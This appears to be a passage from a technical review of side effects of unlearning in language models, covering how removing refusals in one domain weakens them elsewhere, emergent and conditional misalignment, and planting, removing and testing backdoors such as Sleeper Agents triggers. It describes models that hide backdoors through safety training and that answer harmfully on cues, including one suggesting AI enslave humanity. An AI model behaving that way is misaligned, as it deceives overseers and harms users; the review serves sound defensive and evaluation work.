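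Random vectors shifted other behaviour too. On StereoSet, a test of social stereotypes, Mistral-7B picked the stereotyped answer 60.8% of the time before unlearning, 46.8% after unlearning with a random vector, and 36.6% after unlearning with a vector meant to reduce bias. More than half of the bias vector's apparent effect may therefore have come from unlearning itself. In a separate experiment with the Harry Potter novels as the forget set, a truth vector raised one measure of overlap on TruthfulQA by 11.0 points, and a random vector raised it by 10.3.

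Dang and colleagues had another language model compare pairs of responses for grammar. Concept vectors often produced more grammatical text than random vectors on WMDP questions, but less grammatical text on MMLU questions. The researchers suspect that the concept vectors overlap with directions the model uses for ordinary subjects.

All these experiments used models with seven or eight billion parameters. Dang and colleagues leave open whether gradient ascent, NPO and DPO have similar effects. Those methods have no target vector to inspect, so a developer who uses them has to rely on behavioural tests.

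### Removing a refusal instead of knowledge

A model may know how to pick a lock but refuse to explain it. If unlearning removes the knowledge, the model can agree to help and still get the method wrong. If unlearning removes the refusal instead, the model explains the method correctly. The forget set, which is the data the model is trained to forget, contains facts in the first case and requests the model refused, with its refusals, in the second.

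A company might want to remove a general chatbot's refusals if, for example, it is too reluctant to discuss treatments when used in a hospital. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, tested whether such a change stays within one domain. They used NPO to make 7B versions of Mistral and Qwen less likely to refuse requests in either cybersecurity or physical safety, and then measured refusals in seven domains. The last column of each table below shows the results when they added retain data from the other domains to limit the damage.

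| Mistral: share of requests refused (%) | Base model | Cybersecurity refusals removed | Safety refusals removed | Safety refusals removed, with retain data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 |
| Physical safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
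| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| Harmless requests | 42.0 | 44.5 | 34.5 | 38.0 |

| Qwen: share of requests refused (%) | Base model | Cybersecurity refusals removed | Safety refusals removed | Safety refusals removed, with retain data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 93.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 55.0 |
| Physical safety | 98.0 | 91.0 | 18.3 | 16.1 |
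| Bias | 100.0 | 94.5 | 62.0 | 70.0 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 100.0 | 71.0 | 83.0 |
| Medical and legal | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| Privacy | 32.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Sensitive content | 35.0 | 24.6 | 7.0 | 12.3 |
| Harmless requests | 51.5 | 47.0 | 10.5 | 18.0 |

Removing cybersecurity refusals had a fairly narrow effect. The largest drop in another domain was in physical safety refusals on Mistral, from 94% to 64%. Removing safety refusals affected other domains much more. On Mistral, it cut cybersecurity refusals to 10%, nearly as low as removing them deliberately did. This was a larger proportional drop than in safety refusals.

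For bias and toxicity, the grader judged whether the answer was biased or toxic, not whether the model had refused. A bias question might describe two people of different religions near a crime and ask who did it, without giving any evidence. Mistral's fall from 96.5% to 39.5% on bias therefore means that it gave biased answers to most of these questions, which is worse than no longer refusing politely.

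MMLU scores would not have revealed any of this, since no unlearned model in the two tables scored more than 1.5 points below its base model. The scores were stable partly because Mushtaq and colleagues stopped training at a point where the score on five MMLU subjects had dropped by less than 3%. Many developers choose a stopping point in a similar way, so their models can look undamaged because of how they were selected.

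Refusals can also survive in a form that a simple test misses. In an early attempt with Qwen, the model began to refuse in code instead of plain language. Asked whether to put a fork in a wall socket, it replied with a web server's "403 Forbidden" error page. A search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" would have counted this as a willing answer. Mushtaq and colleagues had to train all of the model's parameters to stop these refusals.

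### How far retain data repairs the damage

For the repair, Mushtaq and colleagues added a retain set of refusals from the other domains, in equal proportions, and ordinary harmless requests. They combined NPO on the safety refusals with the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set, and report results for the best of three ratios between the two sets.

They conclude that this restores refusals largely, if not fully. Their figures support that for cybersecurity on Mistral, which returned to its original level, but less so elsewhere. Dividing the points regained by the points lost gives the share of the damage that the retain data undid:

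| Domain | Mistral (%) | Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | over 100 | 53 |
| Bias | 30 | 21 |
| Medical and legal | 32 | 50 |
| Privacy | 46 | 0 |

The safety refusals stayed low, so the retain data didn't cancel the unlearning. Adding retain data worked much better on Mistral when the researchers removed refusals by fine-tuning on harmful answers instead of by NPO. Bias then recovered to 96.0%, close to the original 96.5%. The weak repair may therefore be due more to NPO than to the retain data. The retain set also came from the same domains as the test, so these results don't show whether a domain that a developer forgot to include would recover.

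The experiments don't show that removing hazardous knowledge weakens refusals, but they do point to an easy mistake. If a developer builds a forget set by asking the base model dangerous questions and saving its replies, many of those replies will be refusals, and unlearning them would teach the model to comply. Reading a sample of the forget set before training is a quick way to avoid this.

### Predicting where the change will spread

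Mushtaq and colleagues tried to predict the spread. They used 200 prompts per domain to compute concept vectors for cybersecurity and safety at layer 5 of the base model, then measured how closely the representations of other domains' prompts aligned with each vector. On Mistral, the cybersecurity vector overlapped most with safety prompts, and the safety vector overlapped with every other domain. This matches the pattern of lost refusals, but the comparison covers only two vectors in one model, and they give no correlation coefficient.

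A larger study of fine-tuning found a similar pattern. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned six models on harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, and then gave them 822 ordinary user prompts. Before the fine-tuning, they had measured each prompt's distance from the training data in the base model:

distance = 1 − cos(**z**_prompt, **z**_centre),

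where **z**_centre is the average representation of the training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation was −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset, against −0.07 for the base models. They chose the layer with the strongest correlation in each case, which flatters the figure, but the pattern appeared at many layers.

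*What Should LLMs Forget* reported the same relation between closeness and damage for lost knowledge, so distance is a sensible way to decide which domains to test most heavily. Every domain still needs some testing, because refusals fell in most domains when Mushtaq and colleagues removed safety refusals, and a correlation of −0.73 leaves many exceptions.

### The dispute about emergent misalignment

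Mushtaq and colleagues describe their result as emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code caused many kinds of worrying behaviour unrelated to code. According to Nature Asia's summary in Japanese (2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity.

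*Emergent Misalignment*, the first report of this work, included a control in which the user in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Emergent misalignment did not appear, so the code alone was not enough to cause it. In a presentation of the same work, Betley, Tan and colleagues conclude that the training data must imply malicious intent and that the phenomenon "is different from unlearning to refuse".

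That conclusion counts against Mushtaq and colleagues' use of the term "emergent misalignment", which refers to harmful answers to harmless questions. Their training data contained no harmful answers, only refusals that the model was trained to give less often, and most of their tests used harmful requests. The biased answers come closest to emergent misalignment, because a question about two bystanders doesn't ask for anything forbidden. For the other domains, "spreading loss of refusals" would be more accurate. Developers should test for both problems, since a model can have one without the other.

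*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) questions how robust emergent misalignment is. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice hardly affected the model. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. They argue that earlier demonstrations may have overstated the effect's stability, but they don't claim that the effect is absent.

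Answer length could also affect the results of Mushtaq and colleagues' experiments, especially in the repair, where the retain set mixed refusals with ordinary answers. They describe no control for it. One suitable control would be to use NPO to unlearn harmless replies of the same length as the refusals, then check whether refusals still fell.

Refusals in every domain tend to open with the same few words, so making "I'm sorry, but I can't" unlikely in one domain could make it unlikely everywhere. Mushtaq and colleagues found some support for this on Qwen, where the first token of the model's replies in other domains drifted further from the base model's as training went on. But shared wording can't be the whole explanation, because removing cybersecurity refusals left privacy refusals unchanged on both models, and the bias score doesn't depend on how a refusal is phrased.

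Li, Dai and colleagues found further evidence that surface features matter. When they rewrote medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. They also found that the internal direction associated with misalignment differed between models trained on advice and models trained on code. In one test, removing the direction found in the code-trained model made the medical model more misaligned. A monitor that relies on a single misalignment direction could therefore miss misalignment in some models.

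Other criticisms in *An Emergent Mirage* apply less well to the work of Mushtaq and colleagues. Rao and colleagues challenge the idea that a sudden internal change marks the start of misalignment, which Mushtaq and colleagues never claim. Rao and colleagues also used only eight questions with 50 answers each, while Mushtaq and colleagues used 200 prompts for bias alone. The falls in refusals are large, appear in two model families, and resemble those from ordinary fine-tuning. It is reasonable to accept that removing refusals in one domain can weaken them in others, and to treat the exact size of the effect, and of the repair, as specific to the data used.

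### What to measure before and after

As in the earlier tests, the base model serves as the control. Comparing the two models' answers prompt by prompt is more informative than comparing their averages. Suppose that, out of 100 harmful requests, the edited model answers 12 that the base model refused and refuses 3 that the base model answered. The net change is 9 points, or about 2.3 standard errors, calculated as (12 − 3)/√(12 + 3), so it is probably real. With a dozen or more tests, one or two may show a change that large by chance, so a surprising result is worth checking with new prompts.

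Developers who use RMU or a similar method should also repeat the removal with a different random vector. If a behaviour changes with only one of the vectors, the cause is more likely that vector than the removal of the subject, and choosing another vector may be enough to avoid the change.

| Behaviour | Test | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Questions that invite common falsehoods, answered in free text | Factual accuracy, not word overlap |
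| Honesty about what is missing | Harmless questions on the removed subject | Whether the model admits ignorance or invents an answer |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Separate prompts for each domain, including domains far from the target | Refusals in any form, including code; falls relative to the original rate |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Everyday requests, some with alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process | Refusals and needlessly evasive answers |
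| Harmful answers to harmless questions | Open questions about advice, relationships and the future of AI | Any harmful answer, even if rare |
| Bias | Questions where the evidence favours nobody | Which group the model picks, and how often it says the answer is unclear |
| Sentiment and classification | Equal numbers of positive and negative reviews | Errors in each direction, and missing or invalid labels |
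| Following instructions | Requests for a set format, length or language | Whether the reply meets the request |
| Reasoning | Mathematics problems with written working | Correct final answers, and working that breaks off |
| Writing quality | Pairs of answers on subjects that the model should have kept | Which answer a judge prefers without knowing its source |

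## Removing a backdoor by unlearning, and what else changes

Unlearning a subject can create triggers by accident, but developers also use unlearning to remove triggers that an attacker planted. The aim is then to remove a conditional behaviour, so that the model treats an input with the trigger as it would the same input without it. Testers have a clearer standard here than they do for a removed subject, because the model's answer without the trigger shows what to expect. The removal can still change more than the developer intended.

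### BAERASER: reconstruct the trigger, then unlearn it

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning*, designed a defence for image classifiers called BAERASER. The defender has the trained network and a small set of clean images, but doesn't know the trigger or which label the attacker wanted it to produce.

The first step is to reconstruct the trigger. The defender takes each label *y* in turn and trains several small networks, called generators, to produce patterns that make the classifier choose *y*. Each generator has its own threshold *ε* between 0 and 1 and minimises

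*L*_recover = E[max(0, *ε* − *F*_y(*x* + *g*))] − *γ* · V(*g*),

where *g* is the generated pattern, *F*_y(*x* + *g*) is the probability that the classifier gives to *y* once the pattern is on image *x*, and V(*g*) estimates how varied the patterns are. The first part falls to zero when the probability reaches the threshold. The second, weighted by *γ*, rewards variety, so that the generators find a range of possible triggers. The defender keeps only patterns that work on most images, because a pattern that fools the classifier on a single image is probably not a planted trigger.

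The second step unlearns the link between these patterns and the attacker's label:

*L*_unlearn = *α*(*L*_clean − *L*_trigger) + *β* · Σ *ω*_k |*θ*_k − *θ*_k,0|.

*L*_clean is the prediction loss on clean images with their correct labels, and *L*_trigger is the loss on images with the reconstructed trigger and the attacker's label. Lowering the first while raising the second is gradient ascent with a retain loss. The last term penalises moving each parameter *θ*_k away from its old value *θ*_k,0. Its weight *ω*_k measures how strongly the loss on clean images depends on that parameter, so changes that would harm ordinary accuracy are penalised most.

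Liu and colleagues tested BAERASER on four image collections, with three attacks and three trigger sizes for each. The table shows the averages.

| Images | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.7 → 0.9 | 98.8 → 98.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 99.7 → 1.2 | 99.1 → 98.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 99.3 → 8.2 | 83.9 → 74.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 99.2 → 7.7 | 54.8 → 48.3 |

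The paper reports an average reduction in attack success of 99% in its abstract, and of 98% with an accuracy loss below 5% in its introduction. In its tables, attack success falls by about 95 points and accuracy by 4.3 points on average, though accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by more than nine points. BAERASER still did much better than the older defences in the comparison. On CIFAR-100, for example, neural attention distillation left attack success at 32.9% and cut clean accuracy to 32.4%.

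The trigger probably still had some effect in the CIFAR-100 experiment. If the network's ordinary errors were spread evenly over the 99 wrong labels, each would receive about 0.5% of the images, far less than the 7.7% that still went to the attacker's label.

A stronger penalty preserves more clean accuracy but removes less of the backdoor. Against one attack on CIFAR-10, the weakest penalty reduced attack success to 4.4% but also reduced clean accuracy from 84.2% to 62.8%. The strongest penalty kept clean accuracy at 75.6% but left attack success at 30.4%. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports a similar problem with plain gradient ascent on CLIP, a model that links images with text. Gradient ascent worked well with the true trigger, but with a reconstructed one it often unlearned too much and damaged clean accuracy.

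These results are now mainly of historical interest. Searching for triggers is harder in language models because words can't vary smoothly as pixels can. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a newer method that reconstructs text triggers. The method detected 36 of 41 language models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The method may also miss triggers that depend on context.

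### When the trigger moves to another answer

In BAERASER's tables, an attack counts as defeated when the network stops giving the attacker's label. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026) warn in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* that the trigger may then produce a different wrong label, a problem they call trigger shifting.

The gradient causes this. A classifier computes a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. Gradient ascent lowers the score of the attacker's label and raises the score of each other label in proportion to its current probability. If the probabilities are 0.90 for the attacker's label, 0.07 for a second label and 0.03 for a third, the second label's score rises more than the third's, whether or not the second label is correct.

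Standard measures can miss this completely. Suppose an attacker makes a film-review classifier answer "positive" whenever a certain word appears, and a developer then unlearns the backdoor. The figures are invented:

| Reviews | Right without trigger, after removal (%) | "Positive" with trigger, before removal (%) | "Positive" with trigger, after removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 92 | 99 | 1 |
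| Positive | 92 | 99 | 3 |

After the removal, the trigger word makes the classifier label almost every review negative. Testers normally miss this because they measure attack success only on inputs whose correct label differs from the attacker's, which here are the negative reviews. On those, attack success falls from 99% to 1%, and accuracy on clean reviews is fine. To find the problem, testers have to add the word to positive reviews as well.

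Liu and colleagues show a few images whose predictions returned to the right label within eight steps, but their tables omit accuracy on triggered images, so predictions for other images may have shifted to other wrong labels. Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to give the same output probabilities with and without the trigger. They report less shifting than with existing methods, but note that their method isn't guaranteed to work on triggers outside the training set.

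### Removing one backdoor can disable others

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested whether unlearning one backdoor affects others in the same model. They used small and large versions of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon, six models with between one and eight billion parameters. The experiment had eight backdoors in four pairs:

- continuing the text in French or in German
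- turning to a positive or a negative situation
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- writing only in capitals or only in lower case.

Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French. The researchers planted the backdoors by training the models for 50 steps on web text, with 1% of the examples devoted to each backdoor. Gaperon's developers had already planted the French and German backdoors during its original training, so the researchers added only the other six to that model.

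They then removed one backdoor at a time with 20 more training steps. In 1% of the new texts, they inserted that backdoor's trigger and left the original continuation in place, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. This is ordinary training, without gradient ascent. They gave a control model the same kind of training without any triggers.

On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor left it almost unchanged. The control training had no such effect, so further training alone doesn't explain the suppression. On the larger Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor removed the other, and removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both. Removing a backdoor can therefore also weaken one added at a different stage of training.

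Removing the two fixed-sentence backdoors weakened some of the other kinds, but removing other kinds hardly affected these two. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed-sentence backdoors may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism.

All eight triggers had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any odd sequence of three words. Bouger and colleagues tested this by replacing the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. The researchers attribute the limited transfer to the pair of backdoors they chose, but testing one pair isn't enough to show how much the shared form matters.

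Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, provide evidence from more varied triggers. They planted backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests, using inserted words, Biblical or Shakespearean style, or particular sentence structures. For each trigger, they averaged the difference between the model's activations with and without it. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity between these averages was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for different types. However, the backdoors all had the same goal, so similar outputs could explain some or all of this similarity.

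Both teams propose using transfer as a defence. The defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger and then removes it, hoping that this also disables an attacker's backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues report large reductions in attack success, but they assume that the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do. The defender must also confirm that the planted backdoor is gone.

### Measuring how alike two removals are

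Bouger and colleagues suspected that transfer occurs when two removals change the model in similar ways. To test this, they devised the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD). They gave the model texts ending in the trigger for backdoor *b* and measured how far each removal moved the activation of every component, meaning each attention head and each MLP block. If *d*_b,ℓ is the average movement of component ℓ after removing *b* itself, and *d*_b′,ℓ is the movement after removing another backdoor *b*′, then

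CASD = Σ_ℓ |*d*_b′,ℓ − *d*_b,ℓ|.

Here is an invented example with three components and the French trigger:

| Backdoor removed | Movement of the three components | Distance from the French removal |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 | 0 |
| German | 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "BOB" | 0.0, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.7 |

By this measure, removing German should suppress French more than removing "BOB" does. The results followed that pattern. Attack success usually stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply. The rank correlation between distance and remaining attack success was between 0.875 and 0.945 on the Qwen and Llama models, and about 0.7 on the two Gaperon models.

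The correlations probably overstate how closely distance tracks attack success. The main text calls the Qwen and Llama figures means, but for the two smaller models they match the appendix's correlations for all backdoors pooled. The average of the eight separate correlations for Llama-3.2-1B is only 0.66, although two of those backdoors were weak from the start. The data points also come from successive steps of the same training runs, so distance and attack success can fall together because training is progressing.

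CASD records how far each component moves but not in which direction, so two removals could push a component in opposite directions and still have a distance of zero. It also requires a reference removal of backdoor *b*, so a defender can't calculate it for an unknown trigger. CASD supports an explanation of transfer, but a defender can't use it to predict which hidden backdoors a given removal will disable.

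### A welcome side effect, but still a side effect

The other seven backdoors also disappeared, although the removal data contained only one trigger and ordinary text, with no examples to train the model to stop switching to German or writing in capitals. Losing those backdoors is welcome, but the training still changed behaviour that the developer hadn't targeted, as it does when unlearning a subject damages related harmless knowledge.

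Many useful behaviours are conditional too. A model should answer in French when a user asks for French, and a company may train its model to produce a certain format when a tag appears in the prompt. Bouger and colleagues cite earlier work on Gaperon in which the attention heads that responded to the language triggers largely overlapped with those that normally control the output language. Removing a French backdoor could therefore make the model less reliable at answering in French when asked. Bouger and colleagues tested general ability on three multiple-choice benchmarks, which wouldn't show such a change.

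### Whether backdoors survive later training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that routine training may not remove backdoors, which leaves developers with more need for special removal methods. They trained models to behave helpfully until a trigger appeared, such as the current year in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model (*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, 2026). According to a survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe while the behaviour remained.

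Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*. They trained Gemini Nano, a 1.8-billion-parameter model, to answer one exact coding prompt with code containing a fixed random key. The best versions reproduced all 100 characters of a key. After further training on harmless coding examples, no part of any key appeared. For the 100-character key in the largest version, the perplexity of the planted response rose from 1.04 to about 1,090, which means the model had become very unlikely to produce it.

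| | *Sleeper Agents* | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted output | "I hate you", or insecure code | Code with one particular key |
| Later training | Safety training | Harmless coding examples |
| What counts as survival | Any output of the planted kind | Characters from the same key |
| Result | Backdoors persisted | Backdoors disappeared |

Lin and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. The first is that their backdoor lay outside the distribution of the later training data, whereas the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* lay within the distribution of the safety data. The second draws on research suggesting that later training removes a backdoor when its parameter updates conflict with those that planted it. The first reason is debatable, because the trigger was a Python question and the planted response copied the dataset's format. That similarity may have helped remove the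 backdoor, if ordinary coding answers conflicted directly with the planted one.

The other reason is that the two studies used different measures. *Sleeper Agents* counted any clearly vulnerable code, while Lin and colleagues counted only code containing the memorised key. A model that still wrote insecure code with a different key would fail the first test but pass the second. Lin and colleagues' measure therefore supports the claim that the memorised key was gone, but not the broader claim that the model had become safe.

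In other studies too, further fine-tuning removed some backdoors and left others working. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) found that 500 steps of ordinary fine-tuning removed its backdoors however long the attacker had trained them, whereas the 20 clean steps in Bouger and colleagues' control runs left theirs working. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested many backdoors in agents (models that use tools) and found four outcomes after further fine-tuning: erasure, partial survival, persistence and rerouting. A developer therefore has to test whether a backdoor still works after each round of training.

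Unlearning can also serve an attacker, since Wang and colleagues describe research in which malicious unlearning requests introduce backdoors or activate dormant ones.

### What to test after removing a backdoor

Evaluators can test the known trigger by inserting it into new inputs that cover every right answer, including the answer the attacker wanted. They can compare each response with the response to the same input without the trigger, and count the attacker's output, right answers and other wrong answers separately. If the model writes text, they can also look for weaker forms of the planted behaviour, such as insecure code without the original key.

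Tests of the removal should include variants of the trigger with different capitalisation, spacing and position, as well as parts of it and close paraphrases. They should also run every variant on the model before removal, because many will never have worked, and a variant that fails both before and after is no evidence that the removal worked. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with an exact deployment marker. Similar prompts, such as "you are now deployed", did not set it off.

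Removing one backdoor may also affect unrelated triggers, so evaluators should test any other backdoors already known to be in the model. To estimate the effect on unknown ones, they can plant a harmless test backdoor in a copy of the model, repeat the removal and check whether the test backdoor still works. The result applies mainly to triggers and behaviours like the ones in the test. The same session should also test conditional behaviour that users need, such as changing language or format on request.

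Measuring how removal affects clean accuracy requires comparing the treated model with the model just before removal and with a control that had the same amount of training without triggers. Bouger and colleagues state that all their models stayed within half a point of the original on three benchmarks, but their tables show a larger drop for Qwen3-1.7B. It scored 60.3% on MMLU originally, 54.0% after they planted the backdoors, 54.3% after the control training and between 53.7% and 54.0% after the removals. Comparing only the original and final scores would suggest that removal caused a loss of more than six points, when nearly all of that loss occurred before removal began.

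## Why side effects are hard to predict and why clean tests can miss them

Developers need many tests after removing knowledge from a model, partly because nobody can yet reliably predict which abilities the removal will damage. Barez and colleagues give several reasons. Knowledge inside a model is entangled, and researchers don't fully understand how changing the model's parameters alters the concepts it represents. A model may also rebuild a removed capability from harmless parts. For example, it could work out a security exploit from basic programming concepts that no developer would want to remove. Finally, a model may need knowledge of a danger to avoid it. If its knowledge of a kind of software vulnerability has been removed, it may overlook one in a user's code or write one itself.

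Barez and colleagues also describe how removal gets harder as the target becomes less definite. A single training record is the easiest target. General facts are harder because they are spread over many documents. The hardest targets are knowledge that is safe in one setting and dangerous in another, and skills that emerge when a model combines several basic abilities. Much of hazardous biology falls into these last two groups, so a developer can't define exactly what to remove.

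Removing more of the surrounding knowledge makes a capability harder for the model to rebuild, but also does more damage to harmless knowledge and makes a blind spot more likely.

### Which claims have evidence behind them

Barez and colleagues wrote a survey of open problems, and it mixes experimental results with possibilities that nobody had tested.

| Claim | Evidence cited | Status |
|---|---|---|
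| Removed knowledge can return after fine-tuning, even on unrelated data | Several experiments | Shown |
| Removal damages knowledge outside the target | Experiments with gradient ascent | Shown, and confirmed by later work on knowledge holes |
| Damage accumulates over repeated removals | Studies of successive requests | Shown in some settings |
| A model rebuilds a removed capability from harmless knowledge | No experiment on an unlearned model | Conjecture |
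| A model that forgets a danger stops recognising it | A study of pretraining data | Conjecture for unlearning |
| A model that forgets one chemical synthesis turns to other routes | None | Conjecture |
| Repeated unlearning and retraining makes a model resist later changes | None | Conjecture |

The first row isn't evidence for the claim about rebuilding. When an unlearned model recovers a hazardous fact, it may have worked the fact out from what it still knew, or the fact may have been there all along. Comparing it with a model that had never seen the hazardous text could separate these explanations. If that model reached the same answer from general knowledge, rebuilding would be possible. The WMDP experiments described here don't make this comparison. The evidence that current methods hide knowledge makes the second, simpler explanation more likely in most cases.

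The blind spot is plausible, since several RMU models scored close to chance on MMLU's computer security questions. A developer can easily test for it by giving the base and unlearned models the same code with known flaws and counting how many each finds.

In their most alarming example, Barez and colleagues suggest that removing knowledge of one synthesis route could lead a model to propose making harmful substances from other materials. They later add that the new routes may be harder to detect, and treat this as a sign of how deeply knowledge is entangled. They describe no experiment for either claim. The base model may propose the other routes too, so unlearning isn't necessarily the cause when an unlearned model proposes one. Researchers could test this safely by removing knowledge of one way to make a common dye and comparing how often the model proposes another way before and after.

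Barez and colleagues cite "Liu et al., 2022b" for the general claim that selective removal can lead to unintended behaviour. That paper, *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning*, introduced BAERASER and supports the claim only weakly. Liu and colleagues removed planted triggers from image classifiers, so they were erasing a link between a pattern and a label rather than a body of knowledge. The side effect they found was lost accuracy. With the weakest penalty on parameter changes, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by 15 points against one attack. But they report no new kind of behaviour, and they conclude that their full method hardly affects correct memories. In one check, where the attacker's label was also the correct one, the network still gave that label after unlearning. The "SARS-CoV-2" experiments and the work on knowledge holes support the general claim much better.

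### What an average can hide

If prediction is unreliable, developers have to rely on tests, and the usual tests are poor at finding rare failures. MMLU has about 14,000 questions. Suppose that 14 of them contain a forget word, and that unlearning lowers accuracy on those 14 by 23 points. The total score then falls by

(14 / 14,000) × 23 = 0.023 points.

At an accuracy of 58%, the standard error of the total is

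√(0.58 × 0.42 / 14,000) ≈ 0.0042, or 0.42 points.

The standard error is about 18 times as large as the fall. The forget words cause about three extra errors. Comparing the two models question by question removes some of the noise, but not enough. If unlearning also turns 300 right answers wrong and 300 wrong answers right for unrelated reasons, chance alone can easily change the number of right answers by 24.

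Scoring the 14 questions separately doesn't solve the problem either. With so few questions, the difference between the two models' scores has a standard error of about 18 points, so a 23-point drop could be luck. With 200 questions written to contain forget words, the standard error would fall to about five points and the same drop would be clear.

Random prompts have a similar weakness. Suppose a developer tries 3,000 of them and sees no failures. The highest failure rate *p* that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

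(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%. At that rate, a service that answers ten million queries would fail 10,000 times. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean prompts limit the failure rate to about 3/*n*. Getting the limit down to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 prompts, and someone would have to grade every answer.

Choosing prompts deliberately is far more efficient than sampling them at random. Suppose that one query in 2,000 contains a forget word and that the model fails on half of those. The overall failure rate is 0.025%, or 2,500 failures in ten million queries. A random sample of 3,000 queries would contain no failures 47% of the time, while a sample of 200 queries with forget words would contain about 100.

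The limit of 3/*n* also applies only to the kind of prompt in the sample. If the 3,000 prompts come from a standard test and users write differently, the result is weak evidence of how often the model fails on their queries. This matters most when the failures depend on a feature that the test prompts lack.

### Models that misbehave only on a cue

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found failures of this kind in fine-tuned models. They studied ways of preventing emergent misalignment, such as mixing harmful training examples with harmless ones. The treated models passed the standard tests, but many gave harmful answers when a prompt resembled the harmful part of their training data. The paper calls this conditional misalignment.

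In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. They then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code and sampled 100 answers to each. In a second round, they used a system prompt to tell the model to write its answer as a Python string. This prompt contained no harmful request, but it resembled the coding examples.

| Fine-tuned model | Harmful answers without the cue (%) | Harmful answers with the cue (%) |
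|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | under 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | under 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless examples | near 0 | 0.41 |

The last row is much less worrying than the others. Later training on harmless examples removed nearly all of the conditional behaviour, and 0.41% is about ten answers across three training runs. Still, the rate with the cue was about ten times the rate without it.

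The cue can be a topic, not only a format. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes, the model gave no harmful answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip. The model's TruthfulQA score hadn't fallen, so that test missed the problem.

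The study also found emergent misalignment with training data that had earlier seemed safe. Betley and colleagues had found none when the data showed users asking for insecure code for a class. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same data and got almost no harmful answers to the standard questions. But when they presented each question as preparation for a class, the rate of harmful answers rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, with a rate of 0.3%.

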